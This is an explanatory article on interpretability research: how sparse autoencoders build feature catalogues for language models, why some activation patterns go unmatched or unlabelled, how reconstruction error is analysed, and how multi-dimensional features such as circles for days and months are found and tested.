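# Unfamiliar activation patterns in large AI models: finding them, matching them to known features, and telling them from artefacts

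## What is a feature catalogue, and what does it mean for a pattern not to fit it?

Much of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models, relies on feature catalogues. A feature catalogue is a list of patterns that a tool has found in one model's internal activity. Each entry has an index number, some example inputs and, usually, a short label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". The largest public collection has tens of millions of entries, but catalogues are still incomplete and many of their labels are poor, so a researcher may find a pattern that no entry seems to describe. The model may have learned something that nobody has described before, or there may be a more ordinary explanation, such as a poor label on an existing entry. The same uncertainty arises with models of proteins, genes and cells, but there researchers can use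 biologists' own classifications as an outside standard.

### Activations, directions and mixed neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called the token's activation at that layer. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space (the linear representation hypothesis). Under this assumption, the further an activation lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

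Single neurons are the easiest candidates for catalogue entries, since each supplies one number in the list and nobody has to search for it. But most neurons seem to be mixed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older vision model fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When a member of the 2023 team scored neurons for interpretability without knowing what he was scoring, the median neuron got zero, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. This was long the standard view of neurons, though some researchers now interpret the mixed ones differently.

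The leading explanation of the mixture is superposition. A space with many dimensions can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so a model can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Bricken and colleagues add that training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. Suppose that a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, which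 gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons, and their usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each unit, or latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

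The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds when it is active. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

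$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation and the second penalises activity among the latents, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. The second term includes $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, because without it the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to compensate, which would leave the copy unchanged.

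In a toy example, the activation is $x = (3.1,\ 3.9,\ 0.2)$ and $c$ is zero. There are four directions, each of length 1 and with an invented meaning.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder, before ReLU | $f_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | $x_1 - x_2 = -0.8$ | 0 |
| Cooking | (0, 1, 0) | $-2x_1 + x_2 = -2.3$ | 0 |
| Numerals | (0, 0, 1) | $x_3 - 0.5 = -0.3$ | 0 |
| French recipes | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | $2.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 12.5 = 5$ | 5 |

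Only "French recipes" is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The activation minus this copy is (0.1, −0.1, 0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.06. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.06 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.56. The other three directions could rebuild the activation exactly, at strengths 3.1, 3.9 and 0.2, but the penalty on their combined activity would be 0.72. Because training minimises the loss, it favours one latent with a slightly wrong copy over three latents with an exact one. The difference between the activation and its copy is the reconstruction error, which is larger in real dictionaries.

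Anthropic's papers call the latents themselves "features". "Latent" is the safer word because it leaves open whether the unit stands for anything the model represents.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had worked with a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. They took activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the SAEs' reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. They counted a latent as dead if it stayed off throughout a sample of ten million tokens. By that measure,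 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

In the working part of the SAE, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Korean and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained on text alone. Another was active on bugs in several programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. The example is now historical, although the paper was posted on arXiv only in May 2026. In its abstract, they acknowledge that the set of features is incomplete and that rigorous ways to judge its faithfulness are lacking. Open collections have meanwhile spread the method widely. *Gemma Scope 2*, from Google DeepMind, has SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range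 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### From examples to a label and a score

Training produces latents without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they share. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models do most of it. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about a third of one per cent, scored 0.8 or better. That is a low yield, though neurons are hard to explain.

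The score usually measures how well an explanation predicts a latent's activity. In Bricken and colleagues' procedure, Claude read examples of the latent's activity and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it predicted how active the latent would be on each token of 60 nine-token passages it had not seen, making 540 predictions per latent. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activity, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The passages covered the whole range of activity because a unit that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one when someone inspects only its strongest examples.

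Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for labelling features and scoring the labels in bulk. One of the scores from their group, EleutherAI, is called fuzzing. According to Neuronpedia, a public website of feature catalogues, a language model receives a label and a passage with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether a latent with that label should be active on those tokens. In some passages the highlighting is random. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the label fit the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

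These grades test whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It is harder to test whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues report having more difficulty with this. A low score is also ambiguous, because it mixes the quality of the latent with the quality of the explanation (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*). The latent may not represent a clear concept, or the labelling model may have failed to identify the concept it represents.

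Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin created, lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, and also holds 8.6 million neurons from nine models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a latent's entry is identified by the model, the SAE and an index number. It shows the examples that activate the latent most strongly, statistics, the tokens that the latent makes more or less likely, and in many cases an automatic label, sometimes with a score out of 100. Visitors can also type in text to see whether the latent activates.

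Latent 20156, in an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, has about as good a catalogue entry as a latent can get, because its labels agree with each other and with its effect on the output. GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and a Gemini model labelled it "dashboard". The tokens it promotes most are variants of "dashboard" and "dashboards", with weights around 2, while its strongest weight against any token is only 0.36. It is active on 0.003 per cent of tokens.

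### Three ways of not fitting

A pattern can fail to fit because the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Rarity explains much of this gap. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold just below one divided by the number of working latents in the dictionary. This rule held roughly for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It implies that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents.

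The 60 per cent figure depends on how the team searched for each concept. They gave the model the concept's name, took the five most active latents, had Sonnet label them, and asked a person whether any label singled the concept out. A borough would count as missing if its latent came sixth or had a vague label. The information can also be present when a concept has no latent of its own. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. Similarly, if "French recipes" is removed from the toy dictionary above, the other three directions can still rebuild the activation, but the catalogue no longer has an entry for recipes.

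Sometimes the latent exists but lacks a convincing label. One latent in Gemma 3 27B had no label on Neuronpedia, although it is active on nearly 3 per cent of tokens and would be easy to name, since the tokens it promotes are closing brackets. Another, active on 0.001 per cent of tokens, has the label ".com or specific contexts", which rules out almost nothing, and no better label is apparent from the tokens it promotes ("in", "s", "dispatch", "spawn"). A label can also be too broad. Neuronpedia labels one latent "image attributes and specifications", but apart from "Altman", nearly everything it promotes is a form of "alt", the name of one image attribute in web pages.

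Labels for the same latent can disagree. GPT-4o mini gave one latent in Gemma 2 2B the label "terms related to scientific analysis and results reporting", whereas two Gemini models labelled it as Markdown formatting, the hash signs and asterisks that mark headings and bold type. The Gemini labels match the tokens the latent promotes, which are hash signs and asterisks, but this agreement is partly built in because the prompt used to generate those labels includes the ten most promoted tokens. The same prompt specifies a label of 3 to 20 words. For one unit, whose strongest tokens included "Lookout", "locked", "time" and "DIAG", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead produced many paragraphs of conjecture without reaching a label, and Neuronpedia stored them as the explanation.

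Finally, a latent may have a good label but no counterpart in another catalogue or in a taxonomy, which is a classification that people drew up without reference to the model. Whether it has a counterpart depends on the rule for counting two entries as the same. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small model from different random starting points and paired latents by the correlation of their activity over about 41 million tokens. Their latent for Arabic script had a partner in the other copy with a correlation of 0.91, and the one for DNA sequences had a partner at 0.92. Latents matched neurons much less closely in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 82 per cent of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3.

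Whether a pattern has a match also depends on the catalogue's size. A single "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary of 1 million corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the dictionary of 34 million, which is called feature splitting, so a one-to-one matching rule would leave most of the eleven unmatched. A group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries had no related latent among its neighbours in the smallest, so those latents are unmatched against the smallest dictionary but ordinary against a larger one. A pattern is therefore unmatched only relative to a named catalogue or taxonomy and a stated matching rule. A latent in a protein model, for example, might be easy to describe and still correspond to no term in the Gene Ontology, the standard vocabulary for what genes do.

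### Four explanations to tell apart

However a pattern fails to fit the catalogue, it may still represent a known concept that the matching missed. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One preferred letters and one preferred digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The clue was the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. The third latent favoured base64 strings that encode readable text, and its strongest examples decoded to such text, while those of the other two did not. An automatic labeller that did not decode the strings could easily have reported the latent as unexplained.

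The pattern may be an artefact of the tool. When the same team limited its SAE to 512 latents, many of them were active on every instance of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. This was odd, because nothing so simple needed to take up capacity in that layer. In larger dictionaries, the P latent split into many latents for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. The single P latent resulted from forcing all of these into too small a dictionary.

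A pattern that doesn't fit the catalogue may also be noise, a chance coincidence of activity that would not recur in fresh data. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. The team left both groups out of its later analyses. It is easy to read too much into a pattern that rests on so few cases. But a rarely active latent is not necessarily noise, because the latent for a rare concept will also be rarely active. The dashboard entry above, for example, is both rare and clear.

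The remaining possibility is new structure, which the model represents and uses but the catalogue has no entry for. There are degrees of newness. The smallest Claude dictionary, for example, had no entry for earthquakes, a concept people already know. A pattern that people have no word for either would be a much larger discovery and would need correspondingly better evidence, since a missed match, a dictionary of the wrong size or chance would all produce the same empty search result.

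Three kinds of experiment help to separate these cases. Steering means adding or amplifying a direction in a running model to see how its output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Ablation means removing a direction or component to see what is lost. When Bricken and colleagues switched off their Arabic latent, the small model became worse at predicting Arabic script. A null model is a version of the data, model or tool with the structure of interest removed, used to see what the method reports when there is nothing to find. Bricken and colleagues made an early one by randomly shuffling their trained model's weights and training an SAE on the result. The SAE still produced latents. Many were active on a single token each, such as "file" or "nature", and would have been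 easy to label, while most of the others made no sense to the team.

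## How much of a model's activity is missing from its catalogue?

An SAE's copy of an activation is never quite exact, and whatever the copy leaves out has no entry in the catalogue. The difference between the two is called the reconstruction error, and in the toy example above it was the vector (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Because the error has a direction as well as a length, researchers can study it much as they study activations, for example by checking which tokens produce large errors or whether the errors share directions.

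### Variance explained

The usual summary figure is the share of variance explained. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where Var adds up the variance of every coordinate over a sample of tokens. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0.

An SAE can miss a concept entirely and still explain more of the variance than an SAE that captures it. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The first is 10 on English tokens and −10 on French ones, with equal numbers of each, so its variance is 100. The second is 10 on the one token in a thousand that mentions a nerve agent and 0 on all others, so its variance is about 0.1. One SAE copies the first coordinate exactly and always returns 0 for the second. It has no direction for nerve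 agents in its dictionary and loses half of the activation's squared length on the token that mentions one, but it explains 1 − 0.1/100.1, or 99.9 per cent, of the variance. Another SAE copies the second coordinate exactly but returns 9 and −9 for the first. Its error has a variance of 1, so it explains only 99.0 per cent.

Another measure, loss recovered, is based on how much the model's predictions worsen when researchers replace an activation with the SAE's copy and let the rest of the model run. A score of 100 per cent means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0 per cent means it does as badly as with the activation set to zero. Zeroing an activation usually makes predictions much worse, so high scores can be easy to reach. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from OpenAI, in which GPT-4, using copies from an SAE with 16 million latents, predicted text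 only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Predicting the error from the activation

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent outside the catalogue. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what makes up this kind of remainder, which they call dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Dropping the early tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

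One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation, using a single probe vector $a$:

$$a \cdot x \approx \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

It accounted for between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation, depending on the SAE. A harder regression used a matrix $B$ to predict the whole error vector:

$$Bx \approx x - \hat{x}$$

This accounted for 15 to 72 per cent. The paper's abstract summarises the results as over 90 per cent for the length and about half for the vector, but they vary widely between SAEs.

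Missing features would explain why the length is so predictable. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions, which have strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The probe is the sum of the two directions, weighted by those strengths. If only the first feature is active, the probe returns 3 × 3 = 9, which is the squared length of the error. If both are active, it returns 9 + 16 = 25, again the squared length. Features that the SAE did learn don't change the result if they are perpendicular to the missing ones. Real features are only nearly perpendicular and vary in strength, so the fit is imperfect.

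Engels and colleagues tested some more mundane explanations. The SAEs' copies were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, and a regression that only corrected this shortfall would predict errors pointing the same way as the activation (cosine similarity near 1). The actual similarity was about 0.5. Outside the first few layers, token identity, activation length and the model's loss were all much worse predictors of the error's size than the full activation.

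They propose that the error has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Unlearned features are directions that a larger dictionary could include. The dense part is anything in the activation that a sum of a few directions cannot express, such as noise or a nonlinear representation. Introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

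The regressions separate only the error that a linear map can predict from the error that it cannot. Engels and colleagues argue that the linear part is mostly unlearned features and dense material, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. To test this, they treated an SAE's copies as activations, since each copy is a sum of known directions. They hid some dictionary entries from the SAE and added noise either to these artificial activations, to imitate dense material, or to the SAE's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates followed the two kinds of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But a similar test with sums of random directions did not work, so the division of real activations' error into unlearned features, dense material and introduced error remains a hypothesis.

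### What larger dictionaries leave behind

A large enough dictionary would remove the whole error if all of it consisted of unlearned features. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had smaller errors, but almost all of the improvement came from the linear part. The nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance, though it shrank somewhat in other layers. When Engels and colleagues extended the trends to still wider SAEs, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part. If the trends continue, some linear error would remain at any width.

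Larger SAEs also do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying the size of a small SAE's error on a token by a constant gave a good prediction of the size of a large SAE's error on that token.

The linear and nonlinear parts differ less than this might suggest. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic labelling. These differences are in the expected direction but are too small to show that the nonlinear part contains no features. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, since each part worsened them roughly in proportion to its size. A slower, more careful method of choosing latents for each activation reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

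### How common a concept has to be

Whether an SAE learns a feature depends largely on how often the feature's concept occurs. A latent lowers the training loss only on tokens where it improves the copy. In the two-coordinate example, a nerve-agent latent would remove a squared error of 100 on one token in a thousand, reducing the average error by 0.1. A latent that removed a squared error of 1 on every second token would reduce the average by 0.5, so an SAE with room for only one would do better to learn the common one.

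Templeton and colleagues measured the effect using 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of their four categories. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This method counts the verb "lead" as the metal. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. The threshold is therefore gradual, and is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having an entry in the dictionary.

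| Latents in dictionary | Dead | Live | Even chance at roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | one mention per 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | one mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | one mention per 12 million tokens |

A concept that appears once in 6 million tokens would probably have its own latent only in the largest dictionary. Larger dictionaries also need more text. If an SAE required a thousand examples of a concept to learn it, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens of training data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's mattered, because the two texts were very similar.

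### Dictionaries for one subject

Making rare concepts common in an SAE's training text is an alternative to building a vast dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) create specialised SAEs by taking a small sample of text on a subject, retrieving similar passages from a large general corpus, and training an existing SAE further on those passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then trained an SAE for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. For comparison, they trained the same starting SAE further on the general corpus. With similar numbers of active latents, the specialised SAE's copies of the model's activity damaged the model's predictions on physics text less than the comparison SAE's copies did. More of the rare words in physics papers were also among the ten tokens most promoted by at least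 one of the specialised SAE's latents. This is an indirect sign of better coverage, since a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training loss that gives more weight to the worst copies:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets the tilt. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at $t = 1$ and 4.9 at $t = 10$. A rare concept that the SAE reconstructs poorly therefore adds much more to the tilted loss than to the average. In a trial on a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it produced latents that were broader but easier to explain. Specialised SAEs trained with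 the ordinary loss were no easier to explain than the comparison SAE.

The main practical test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their short biographies. It had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The team removed gender-related latents and tested the classifier on both sexes in both professions. The table gives its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handled worst, which was 24.4 per cent before any latents were removed.

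| SAE | After removal | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut SAE | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With a full dictionary, retraining the classifier almost erased the advantage of specialisation. The advantage was much larger, and held up better after retraining, when the general dictionary had lost most of its latents, which is closer to the case of a missing concept. But gender is not a rare concept, and the base model had only 70 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about rare concepts in large models.

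O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Google's general SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. A linear map could also predict less of the medical SAEs' error, as we would expect if they had learned more of the relevant features. O'Neill and colleagues say the nonlinear part of the error was smaller too, but this seems to conflict with their own measurements, in which the nonlinear share of the activation's variance was higher.

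In both projects the language model stayed the same and only the SAE's training text changed, so how often a concept appears in that text must matter, whatever part the model's own training plays. But someone has to choose a specialised SAE's subject in advance, which makes it better suited to searching a suspected gap than to discovering new ones.

### Open dictionaries in 2026

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) compares the fidelity of three open collections. It defines fidelity as 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the activation's length, measured at the last token of each prompt. The toy example scores 0.95 by this measure. *Gemma Scope 2* scored 0.90 to 0.96 across the layers tested in Gemma 3 4B, the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) scored 0.45 to 0.73 on a 9-billion-parameter model, and the older Llama Scope scored 0.26 to 0.55 on Llama 3.1 8B.

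Fidelity differs from variance explained. In the worst Qwen result, the error is 55 per cent as long as the activation, but its squared length is only about 30 per cent of the activation's. A large component common to all activations can also raise fidelity, because the SAE's constant term can copy it without any latents. Results from the last token of a few kinds of prompt may not hold for ordinary text.

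Fidelity is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary covers rare concepts, and the number of latents is a better one. *Qwen-Scope* has dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents, almost none of them dead. The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* lists sizes up to 1 million but generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, a concept would need to appear about once in 256,000 tokens to have an even chance of an entry in the 256,000-latent dictionary. A concept that appeared once in a million tokens would probably have no entry.

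### From the remainder to hidden concepts

A large remainder is weak evidence of hidden concepts, because variance does not measure how many concepts are missing. An unexplained 30 per cent could come from a few common features or a great many rare ones, and some of it may be dense material or errors introduced by the SAE. An unusually large error on one token does not identify what the SAE missed either. Muhamed and colleagues point out that using errors to detect rare concepts does not distinguish one rare concept from another.

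Even when an SAE leaves only a small remainder, it can miss many features. On artificial data, an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering few of the features that generated them. Qian and Scherrer found a related gap in Gemma 3 4B, despite high fidelity scores. They took the model's average activation on prompts for translation into English and subtracted its average on prompts for translation into other languages. Adding the resulting vector at a middle layer switched most outputs into English. Yet the best combination of 50 latent directions captured only about half of the vector at the layers where the switch took effect, compared with about 80 per cent a few layers earlier. Adding or removing latents they had checked by hand left the output language almost unchanged.

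Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that their result depends on the dictionary and on how they selected latents from it, so another dictionary might still contain a few latents that produce the switch.

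## How do researchers find patterns inside one model that nobody asked about?

Researchers who know which concept they want to find usually train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect the concept in a model's activations. A probe for basketball players, for example, needs a list of names, each marked as a player or not. Researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so finding an unexpected pattern requires an unsupervised method, which looks for structure in the activations without labels. Unsupervised methods include SAEs, methods that group similar latents or activations, and methods that pick out activations unlike the rest.

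Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this difference explains the SAE's mixed record. In the unfavourable tests they review, someone had chosen the concept beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on Gemma 2 9B's own activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than SAE steering at making a model write about the concepts. The detection results are not surprising, since an SAE's copy of an activation cannot contain information that the activation lacks and usually loses some.

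The favourable results came from open questions. In earlier work led by Movva, an SAE trained on numerical representations of news headlines helped explain why some headlines attract more engagement. The team picked the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses reached statistical significance more often than those from methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues used a tool closely related to the SAE to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

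An unreliable latent is also less of a problem in this kind of work. Once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label their data for that concept and check whether the pattern holds, without using the latent again.

But Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer the question, so even a familiar concept such as surprise can count. Their argument supports using SAEs as a source of suggestions, but it does not settle whether SAEs find concepts that people have no words for. In both examples, the researchers worked from the labels of individual latents, which can miss a pattern that the SAE has split across several latents or has no latent for.

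### Patterns divided among several latents

An SAE tends to divide a pattern when the model represents a concept in two or more dimensions. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one latent pointing east and another pointing north. Both latents must be active at about 0.71 to rebuild the point halfway between them, for a total activity of 1.41. A latent pointing north-east could rebuild the same point alone, with an activity of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with many latents spread around the circle, and the catalogue will list each of these latents but not the circle itself.

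Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this argument in *Priors in Time*. If a curved structure has at least as many dimensions as the number of latents an SAE can use at once, even neighbouring points on the structure will activate different sets of latents. They suggest that this causes some feature splitting.

Researchers can fix this by putting the latents back together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents with similar decoder directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Mistral 7B, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, cut any link with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected as a cluster.

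Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, but a chain of neighbours can still connect them. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so any cut-off below that links all seven into one cluster. In Mistral's dictionary, a low cut-off merged all the latents into a single cluster and a high one left each one separate, but the cluster for days of the week appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

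Engels and colleagues next isolated the part of the activation that each cluster accounts for. They ran text through the model and the SAE, then used the decoder to rebuild each activation from only the latents in the cluster. They ignored tokens on which none of those latents was active. This gave a set of points for each cluster. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most, then plotted pairs of these directions and looked for shapes.

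On artificial data containing two separate circles in a ten-dimensional space, the procedure recovered both almost exactly. In GPT-2, the researchers grouped about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters. Three of the clusters formed circles, which showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the cluster was active. In Mistral 7B, the researchers again found circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

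### One feature or several

A cloud of points in a plane may combine two unrelated one-dimensional features rather than form a single two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into simpler parts in either of two ways.

The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. To test for this, they calculated the separability index:

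$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the point's two coordinates, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. The minimum is over all rotations of the axes, so a low value means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent.

The rotation is essential. Suppose four equally common seasons lie at (10, 0), (0, 10), (−10, 0) and (0, −10). The coordinates look dependent, since a first coordinate of 10 means the second must be 0. But if the axes turn by 45 degrees, each point has coordinates of about plus or minus 7, in every combination of signs, so knowing one sign doesn't help predict the other. The four seasons therefore reduce to two yes-or-no features. No rotation can split seven equally common points spaced around a circle in this way.

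The parts may also be features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, where a name for one breed leaves the directions for the others at zero. Engels and colleagues call this a mixture, and measure it with

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E\left[(v \cdot f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ and the number $c$ define a line across the plane, and the formula gives the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around any one such line. The width of the band depends on $\epsilon$, which the researchers set to 0.1 for the days of the week. If a large share of the points fall within one band, the cloud probably contains a simpler feature. In tests on artificial features, the best band held 64 per cent of the points for a likely mixture but only 18 per cent for an irreducible feature.

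Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two measures, and days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The tests can therefore narrow a search considerably, but most of the clusters near the top had not stood out by eye, and the researchers could not tell whether these had meanings they had failed to recognise. Much of the search also relied on human inspection. They looked at about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of the 2,700 in Mistral, where they saw no other clear case of an irreducible feature.

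### Moving a point around the circle

A circle in a plot may be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To test whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, roughly what guessing would give.

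For the two more capable models, they changed the activation at the starting day or month. They first fitted a map from the activation to a point on a circle, which for day number $\alpha$ is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

They then replaced Monday's point with another day's, such as Thursday's, and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should move from Wednesday towards Saturday. In the early layers, this change had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. When they placed points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

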